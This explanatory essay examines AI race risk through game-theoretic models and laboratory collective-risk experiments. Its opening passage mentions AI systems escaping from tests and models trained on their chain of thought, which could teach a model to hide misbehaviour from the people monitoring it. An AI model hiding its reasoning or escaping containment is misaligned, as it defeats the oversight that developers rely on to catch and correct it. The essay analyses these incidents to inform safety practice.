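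Other failures have been less dramatic. The CeSIA essay notes that Anthropic has admitted, more than once, to accidentally training its models on their "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this text to catch misbehaviour, and rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good may teach it to hide that misbehaviour. The essay calls this a basic process failure that should have been easy to avoid. It is worrying because the company weakened a safeguard without meaning to.

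Such incidents can raise an estimate of catastrophic risk because they make it more likely that the team in charge is careless. In the opening example, there was a 60% chance that the team was careless, and the overall risk of catastrophe was 34%. Suppose a careless team has an 80% chance of a serious incident in a given year and a careful one has a 20% chance. If an incident happens, the chance that the team is careless rises to 86%, and the overall risk of catastrophe rises to 44%.

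The public mostly sees the incidents that companies detect and disclose. If the careful team publishes all of its incidents and the careless team publishes only one in eight, a published incident is evidence of care. The chance that the team is careless then falls to 43%, and the overall risk falls to 27%. If the careless team publishes one in four, a published incident isn't evidence either way. Ranking companies by how many incidents they have disclosed is therefore risky. The problem is smaller for an attack on another company, because the victim may report it.

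A good investigation can reveal more than the number of incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should find out, including which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total at OpenAI. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report notes. A commenter on the forum version still objected to the company's restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States.

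Finding the cause matters because it bears on the earlier question of whether the flaws are independent. If the escape came from one badly configured test, fixing the configuration may remove most of that danger. If it came from hurried management or a training method that rewards breaking rules, other failures will probably follow. The pauses after the incidents show that developers can react, but not whether they have found the cause.

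The incidents aren't enough to estimate a rate of catastrophe. Even if there had been 20 independent escapes and none had ended in disaster, the true rate of disaster could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation also assumes future escapes will resemble past ones, and a more capable system could do more damage or be harder to stop. On the other hand, an escape from a test doesn't show that a system could take over the world, or that its developers will still be using the same safeguards when they build one that could.

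## Why would rational competitors race when all see the danger?

A developer that knows how to be careful may still skip precautions if a rival is close behind. Unlike a disease or a revolver, a rival reacts to what the developer does, so each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Both may end up running a risk that neither wanted. Game theory, the study of such choices, helps explain when this happens.

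### Four games from one model

In an invented example, two equally capable developers each choose whether to be cautious or to race, which means taking fewer precautions in order to finish first. Winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth *v*, and catastrophe is worth 0 to both. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both are cautious. If only one races, it wins and the risk is 20%. If both race, the risk is *r*. When they make the same choice, each wins half the time. A developer's expected utility is then:

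- 0.95 × (1 + *v*)/2 if both are cautious
- 0.8 if it races and its rival is cautious
- 0.8 × *v* if it is cautious and its rival races
- (1 − *r*) × (1 + *v*)/2 if both race

Changing only *v* and *r* produces four different games:

| Game | *v* | *r* | Both cautious | Racing alone | Cautious while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.5 | 20% | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
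| Stag hunt | 0.9 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Harmony | 0.9 | 30% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does. It gives 0.80 instead of 0.71 against a cautious rival, and 0.60 instead of 0.40 against a racing one. So both race, and each gets 0.60 when both could have had 0.71. Promises don't help, because each developer would gain by breaking its own. A penalty for racing would help if it were certain and took more than 0.2 from the racer.

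The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Here a developer does best to be cautious if its rival is cautious (0.90 against 0.80) and to race if its rival races (0.76 against 0.72). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, or outcomes in which neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both are cautious and 20% if both race. Neither gains by racing against a cautious rival, so the developers need reassurance more than penalties. With these numbers, a developer does better by being cautious if it thinks the chance that its rival will be cautious is above about 29%.

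Chicken is named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A mutual race is now so dangerous that a developer should give way to a rival that is certain to race, but it should still race if it expects the rival to give way. In the stable outcomes, one developer races and the risk is 20%, so the danger of a mutual race deters only one of the two. Each developer also has a reason to convince the other that it will race no matter what. If neither knows who will give way, there is a third equilibrium in which each races with a probability of 78% and the overall risk is about 37%, much higher than in the prisoner's dilemma.

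In the last game, which game theorists call harmony, caution is each developer's best choice whatever the rival does, so two self-interested developers would both be cautious without any agreement.

Everyone knows the risks in all four games, so knowing about the danger isn't enough to prevent a race. A developer would race against a cautious rival if *v*, the value it places on the rival's victory, is below about 0.68, however dangerous a mutual race would be. Whether it would join a rival that is already racing also depends on *r*, the risk of catastrophe if both race. It would join if *r* is below about 47% when *v* is 0.5, or below about 24% when *v* is 0.9. If the rival's victory is as bad as catastrophe (*v* = 0), racing is best at any *r* below 100%.

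What AI executives have said sounds most like a stag hunt, but it is weak evidence about which game they are playing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, and would have good reason to sound willing to pause while planning to continue. Amodei's concern about enforcement fits a prisoner's dilemma at least as well as a stag hunt.

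### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each of any number of teams, *n*, has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

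A team's own success is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. Another team's success is worth 1 − *e* (the *v* of the two-developer model), where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as disaster. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than risk-taking, because a team gains only one point by giving up all its safety.

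Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know.

If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, every team chooses the same safety level. Giving up a little safety raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is that the team's AI becomes more dangerous, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

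*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses

*s* = *x* / (1 + *e* × (*n* − 1))

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take more risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. With two teams and *e* = 1, a team with a capability of 0.5 accepts a 75% risk of disaster, while a team with 1.8 accepts 10%.

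If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff would be about *s* − Δ if it overtook and *s* × (1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader accepts a 70% risk of disaster. If the top two teams are exactly level, they undercut each other until no safety is left.

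The table shows the overall risk of disaster that their formulas give in several cases:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Weight of skill *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 0% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 0% | 1.6% | 27% |

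More enmity between competitors raises the risk because it makes losing worse. The risk falls when skill matters more, because cutting corners then rarely changes who wins. If skill hardly matters, the only equilibrium is for everyone to take no precautions.

More teams usually raise the risk too. When nobody knows any team's capability, each of five teams expects its own recklessness to matter only a fifth of the time, but cutting corners still improves its chance of winning as much as before. When everyone knows every team's capability, adding teams is likely to narrow the gap between the top two. The exception is in the last two rows, where each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues,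 2026) is consistent with the usual result, showing that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. Teams cut corners when they learn that they are losing or that a rival is close behind, and a team that knows nobody's capability can't learn either of these things. But teams that know everyone's capability are sometimes safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each knows both capabilities.

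These results depend on two simplifications. The team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. The teams also choose only once, so none can respond when a rival slows down or speeds up. Later models change one or the other of these assumptions, and some produce very different results.

### When a pause is one of the options

In both models so far, somebody builds the AI whatever happens. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives each side the option of not building it. If neither builds, nothing changes, which counts as 0. A builder who succeeds gains *W*, but with probability *q* the project ends in doom, which costs both sides *D*. Breaking a mutual pause is worth it only if (1 − *q*) × *W* is greater than *q* × *D*, so a pause is stable if *q* is above

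*W* / (*W* + *D*)

A competitor gains by breaking a mutual pause only if the chance of catastrophe is below a certain cut-off. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the cut-off is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the cut-off is 10%, and at 99 times it is about 1%. Below the cut-off the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a stag hunt. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the cut-off, because a competitor who breaks a mutual pause has no one to lose to.

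This result assumes that if both sides pause, neither falls behind the other and nothing else goes wrong. A commenter also questioned how bad doom is relative to how good winning is. Building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age, which would make *W* very large. The author replied that most government decision-makers aren't thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies may be.

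In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman reach a similar view from two assumptions that usually support racing: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about survival. If both are true, they argue, a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that the states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

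*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND, models two countries choosing between normal and accelerated development. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived danger of acceleration, both countries tend to accelerate. When the perceived danger is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, though the countries may still accelerate. This result assumes that both see the same benefits and dangers. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when the model includes risks that accumulate over time.

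The most detailed of these models is by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review. Two states each race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause for safety, with none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and catastrophe costs *C*. (*W* here is the advantage of winning over losing, from 0 to 1.) Racing improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and *σ* measures how much luck affects the result. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

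| Advantage of winning *W* | Luck *σ* | Mutual pause is stable if *C* is above | Pausing is always best if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If the winner takes everything and luck matters little, a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the states are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 they are in harmony. Pausing is easier when luck matters more, because a sprint is less likely to change the result. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in their formulas one of the two states always gets it, so *σ* measures uncertainty about who wins.

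Roussel and colleagues also find an unequal case, which they call "subversion", that the two-developer model lacks. Suppose *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, and one state has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. If the loss from catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause whatever its rival does. The laggard should then race, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader's restraint is reasonable, but it encourages the laggard to take risks.

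Roussel and colleagues say that, unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow catastrophe to be worse than the gain from winning. But Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model already allows this when enmity is low. With *W* = 1, a catastrophic loss of 1.6 is equivalent to an enmity of about 0.38. Two other differences matter more: in Roussel and colleagues' model, states can't give up safety a little at a time, and sprinting doesn't guarantee victory. Two equal states can therefore hold back, whereas two equal teams in the 2013 model give up all their safety if they know they are equal. The case for pausing is also much stronger because Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause removes the whole 15% risk.

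### If the rival will build it anyway

Suppose a developer believes that its rival will deploy a dangerous system if it doesn't do so first. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe then stops mattering to the decision. With probability *π* the system is safe and whoever deploys it gets a prize *V*. Otherwise both sides lose *D*. Deploying also costs *I*. If the loser gets nothing from a safe system, the two positions are worth:

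- Deploying first: *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*
- Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − *π*) × *D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same whether a player or its rival deploys first, so it cancels out. Deploying first is therefore better whenever *π* × *V* is greater than *I*, where *π* is the probability that the system is safe, *V* is the prize and *I* is the cost of deploying. If the system is 80% likely to be safe and costs 8 to deploy, a player will want to go first for any prize above 10. But if catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, deploying has a positive expected value only for prizes above 35. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by it. If the loss were 1,000, the region would extend to 260. A larger loss doesn't lead more players to deploy, but it gives more of the deployments a negative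 expected value.

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying immediately and at the same risk. If each player could count on the other never to deploy, and mutual restraint was worth 0 to both, a player with a prize of 20 would prefer to wait, because deploying has an expected value of −12. So these payoffs also allow mutual restraint, as in a stag hunt. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race has begun, not as a choice that anyone could influence. That may be realistic, but it means the conclusion that the danger can't stop the race depends on assuming the rival won't stop.

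The same cancellation happens in the two-developer model when *r* is 20%. A developer whose rival is racing faces a 20% risk whether or not it joins in, so it only has to compare its chances of winning if it races and if it doesn't. When *r* is higher, joining makes catastrophe more likely, and the danger is again a reason to hold back. So it matters whether a second racer adds to the risk. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give one reason to think it does. Faster development leaves less time at each level of capability for the safety research that the next level needs, so if a second racer makes the first go faster, the risk rises whoever wins.

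### Rivals who can watch and respond

Real races last for years, so a developer can slow down, see what its rival does and speed up again if necessary. The threat of a renewed race can keep both sides to an agreement even if no court or government enforces it.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models how the threat of a renewed race might let rivals share technology. A leading state and a lagging one do research in each period, and any research can cause an accident that harms both. The race ends at some unknown point, when one of them makes a breakthrough. The two can agree that the lagging state will stop its research and the leader will share older discoveries it has already tested. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

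Paying the laggard to stay out of the race works less well than sharing technology with it. After a single large payment, the laggard could keep the money and continue racing. Regular payments wouldn't last, because the leader would have no reason to continue them once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to start racing again.

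Stafford and Trager find that a race is easiest to avoid when one side is far ahead, provided ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, because a laggard with no hope of winning drops out or accepts a deal. If those benefits are larger and the breakthrough matters a lot, avoiding a race may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large, which they call the "Goldilocks effect". In one of their examples, both sides accept the deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race because it might win. If it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it and stops sharing.

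Their historical model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. Only nine of the roughly 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons have done so, though military alliances also help explain this. The comparison holds only if the leader can share useful technology without helping the laggard develop the dangerous kind. Critics of the treaty have worried that civilian help could aid weapons programs, and the same problem may be harder to avoid with AI, since a general advance can serve almost any purpose.

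The two models that Fudenberg and Koh published in 2026 focus on whether competitors can observe each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. Developing it is dangerous but using it is not, so the risk ends when both have stopped. A firm that sees its rival stop will stop too once the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit. For example, it should stop if another year of development would raise its profits by 10% but carry a 12% chance of losing everything. Because each firm knows that the other will see it stop and follow, neither goes past that point.

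If news travels too slowly, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium, since a firm that stops may suffer for a long time before its rival notices. If trust is too low, meaning that each firm thinks it too likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can make things worse for a while. A firm that can quickly find out whether its rival has stopped has less to lose by waiting for the rival to go first, so both may wait and neither stop.

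Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety advances at its own steady pace, and the danger lasts for as long as the most capable system is ahead of it. The danger is therefore a state risk, which continues even during a pause. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety. Three numbers decide which is an equilibrium in the simplest case: the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full racing speed (*g*), how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits (*α*), and how fast its rival's progress lowers them (*β*). The results depend on two levels of yearly danger:

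- Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that and (1 − *g*) × *α*, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*) × *α*, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

Suppose safety advances at half of racing speed, and a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 40% and lowers its rival's by 30%. The two levels are then 5% and 20% a year. If safety advanced at 90% of racing speed, they would fall to 1% and 4%, because firms would give up much less growth by slowing to match it.

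A danger that is "low" by this standard can still make disaster likely. Firms that race at a constant danger of 4% a year have about an 86% chance of disaster within 50 years. They accept this risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model because each is assumed to lose only its own future profits in a disaster, and it already discounts those. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

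Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in the middle range, because a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out. In the illustration, with a discount rate of 15%, restraint can survive a detection delay of up to about three years if the yearly danger is 10%, but less than about eight months if it is 6%. Such delays are a practical concern because AI companies often keep their newest systems private for a time.

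In the 2013 model, by contrast, secrecy makes the race safer. The results differ because the models concern different kinds of information. Learning how far ahead a rival is can tempt a developer to cut corners, whereas learning whether the rival has slowed down lets the developer slow down too without being exploited. Trager also studied information about rivals' relative positions in a 2024 paper with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Andrew Park. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as a study of how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety, and Abraham and colleagues cite it among work on how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. A monitoring scheme might therefore do better to check how much computing power each side is using than to publish a ranking of their systems, although computing power may also reveal something about whose system is best.

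### Do the assumptions hold?

Most of these models assume that a single winner ends the race. That is plausible if the first superintelligence can prevent any others, but much less plausible if several developers reach similar abilities within months of one another. A second system would usually make losing less bad, which raises *v*, but it could cause a catastrophe of its own.

The two-developer model can show the effect. Suppose both systems end up in use, and each independently carries a 5% risk of catastrophe if its developer was cautious and 20% if it raced. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is then 90% if both are cautious, 76% if one races and 64% if both do. With *v* = 0.9, caution is now the better choice whatever the rival does (0.86 against 0.76 if the rival is cautious, and 0.68 against 0.61 if it races), so the game changes from a stag hunt to harmony. With *v* = 0.5,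 it is still a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point in an author's comment, that a pause is easier to sustain if the loser's AI can also cause doom.

The catastrophe may not harm everyone equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the 2013 model gives every firm the same payoff of zero in a disaster. In the race model in *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on developers who skip safety procedures. That assumption fits a faulty product that ruins the company that sold it, but not extinction. The difference matters because a developer can escape a private loss by waiting. In the example based on Tan's model, a player who would be safe if it held back would deploy only for a prize above 35, rather than above 10.

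The players may also disagree about the probabilities. In the stag hunt above, a developer who thinks racing carries no more than the usual 5% risk will race whatever its rival does. The rival, who believes the true figures, will see this and race too, since racing then yields 0.76 and holding back yields 0.72. One sceptic is therefore enough to start a race that the other side fears. Good monitoring wouldn't prevent it, because the sceptic isn't hiding anything.

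Two developers who are equally worried can still disagree about whose work is dangerous. Suppose, in the harmony game, that each thinks its rival's system would carry a 40% risk however the rival behaved, while believing the original figures for its own. Being cautious alongside a cautious rival would now seem to be worth 0.75, and racing 0.80. Against a racing rival, the figures would be 0.54 for caution and 0.62 for racing. Mutual distrust has turned harmony into a prisoner's dilemma. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people who fear disaster most may be the keenest to finish first. (Whether it is right to build for that reason is a separate question.)

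Finally, states and companies are made up of people with different aims. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their model and give the example of an American government that faces an election every four years. A leader who would lose office if a rival country won the race may value the rival's win at 0.5, even though it is worth 0.9 to the leader's country. If racing alone and racing together both carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, the country faces a stag hunt but its leader faces a prisoner's dilemma. Like the president who fights on in a lost war, the leader may choose rationally and still leave the country worse off.

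A divided government or company can also find it harder to reassure a rival. Its leaders may intend to be cautious, but their successors, investors or engineers may not go along. In the stag hunt, a rival will be cautious if it thinks the other side is at least 28% likely to be cautious, so it can still choose caution despite some disagreement within the other side. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival would race even if it were certain that the other side would be cautious.

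## What do people do when they know the chance of a shared loss?

The models in the previous section predict what self-interested competitors would do. Real people may be more trusting or more easily frightened, and laboratory games can test this because the experimenter sets the chance of disaster and tells the players what it is. Most researchers designed these games with climate change in mind, and games that resemble an AI race have appeared only recently.

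### The collective-risk game

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, every player privately chose to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, then saw what the others had paid. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it, depending on the group, and they knew that chance from the start. Players never got their contributions back. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a successful group's contributions paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate.

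The simplest way to reach the target is for everyone to pay €2 a round, which costs each player €20 and leaves her with €20. The table compares this with paying nothing:

| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Average left if all pay €20 | Average left if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

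At 10%, missing the target was the better result for the players, and at 50% the two plans are equally good on average. The failures of the five groups at 90% are surprising, because each member could have kept €20 for certain. Narrowly missing the target is even worse than not trying. If a group collects €114, each player has about €21 left and a 10% chance of keeping it, which is worth €2.10 on average.

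These failures can happen even when everyone understands the odds. At 90%, a player should be willing to pay up to €36 if that completes the target, since she would otherwise have a gamble worth €4. But if she expects the group to fall short whatever she does, she should pay nothing. That makes the game a kind of stag hunt. Players also have a reason to leave the last few euros to somebody else, because whoever pays least in a group always ends up with the most on average, unless everyone is certain to lose everything.

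Ten groups at each level is a small sample. A true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81% could plausibly produce five successes in ten, so the fall from five to one might be partly luck, though the fall from five to none is harder to explain by luck.

### Unequal wealth and pledges

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran the game with 240 students and a 50% risk. A computer made the players' choices in the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it took €2 a round from everyone. In the other half, it took €4 a round from three "poor" players, leaving them with €28, and nothing from three "rich" players, who kept €40. In half of the groups of each kind, players could also announce twice how much they intended to pay, but the announcements were not binding.

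| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Five successes without pledges is far more than Milinski and colleagues found at the same risk. The difference may be due to the head start of €36 that the computer had already collected. From there, players with equal wealth could reach the target and keep €20 each, whereas giving up would leave them with €17 on average.

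Players mostly kept their word. In the equal groups with pledges, groups promised an average total of €29.60 for the last three rounds and paid €30. The rise from two successes to six in the unequal groups is what one would expect if the main problem is coordination, but with so few groups it is only suggestive. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication improved results, though it had no effect on committed free riders.

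In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich paid enough extra to cancel out the unequal start. In the groups that failed, the rich paid €12.83 each, about twice what the poor paid in the rounds when they were free to choose. But the computer had already taken €12 from each poor player, so both sides could feel they had done their share. When Tavoni and colleagues asked whether the rich should pay more in the free rounds, 90% of the poor agreed, compared with 62% of the rich.

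### When nobody knows how much is enough

In the games so far, everyone knew that €120 would prevent the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know the threshold. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

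In some groups, a spinning wheel set the size of the loss or the threshold after everyone had bought their chips, with each value in a known range equally likely.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

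Groups did much worse when they didn't know the threshold, but not when they didn't know the size of the loss. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss.

Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each. A player who buys nothing saves €5.25, after allowing for the small payments she gives up, but she makes the loss certain. Even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than she saves, so it hardly matters to her whether the loss will be €10 or €20.

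If the threshold is instead somewhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer (1% of €15, plus the €0.05 payment), so she is better off not buying an expensive one for €1. But it is worth €2 to the group of ten, so they would do best to buy all 200. Uncertainty about the threshold has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because no single chip is clearly the one that prevents disaster.

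If the range is *W* chips wide, one more expensive chip is worth 15/*W* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This falls below the price of €1 when *W* is greater than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on either side of that line:

| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
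|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | – | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the threshold was between 145 and 155, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. Every group suffered the loss when the threshold was between 140 and 160. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same groups, which leaves only the middle three rows as new evidence.

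Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a more independent test with 240 people at an Australian university, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They used the ten-round game, and a group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90% of groups paid at least that much. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% paid that much. Other groups started with that range and learned halfway through that it was narrower. The share that reached $120 was 40% when the new range was $84 to $156, and 70% when it was $108 to $132. Even the rise from 30% to 70% wasn't statistically significant. Only a fifth of the groups with the narrowest range paid the $132 needed to be sure of reaching the threshold.

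Cooperation didn't collapse here as it did with the poker chips. Groups facing the widest range still paid $101 on average, close to the $107 that would have been best for all six players together. Safety was so expensive that even a group that cooperated perfectly should have accepted a 56% chance of the loss. A disaster therefore doesn't always mean that people failed to cooperate.

Players in all these experiments knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports mixed results on whether groups do worse without that information.

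### Gambling to avoid a certain loss

People might also refuse to pay for safety because of how they think about losses. In the 1979 paper that reported Zeckhauser's revolver problem, Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to choose a sure gain over a gamble but will gamble to avoid a sure loss. Someone who follows this pattern might prefer an 80% chance of losing €400 to losing €300 for sure, even though the gamble loses €320 on average.

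Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study on a large scale in 2020. *How does decision-making change during challenging times?* reports that they fully reproduced the results for choices between a sure outcome and a probable one, but its own Italian participants, who answered during periods of crisis, preferred certainty for losses too. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, which repeated a later problem by Tversky and Kahneman, 84% of people chose the safe option with gains and 56% with losses. So people gamble more when they face losses, but sometimes most still choose the safe option.

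Players in the collective-risk game choose between a certain loss, if they pay, and a gamble, if they refuse. This could help explain why only one group in ten succeeded at a 50% risk, where paying and refusing were equally good on average. But a player may also refuse because she expects the others to refuse, and the results don't show which motive was at work. Barrett and Dannenberg asked their participants about their attitudes to risk and found that these had no discernible effect on how they played. Players' expectations of one another seem to have mattered more.

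If leaders share the bias, it would add to the danger of gambling for resurrection. A president who sees peace terms as a certain loss may fight on even if her own career is safe. Her decision would then depend on how she frames the choice as well as on what she has at stake.

### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 online participants as companies competing to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose "Safe", which moved her forward one step, or "Unsafe", which moved her forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the players split if they were tied.

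Unsafe choices could cost a player everything she had earned. The chance of this was a fixed maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe. It applied only if she won or tied. The table shows what some simple strategies would earn on average in a nine-round race:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe round against a rival who is always Safe |
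|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

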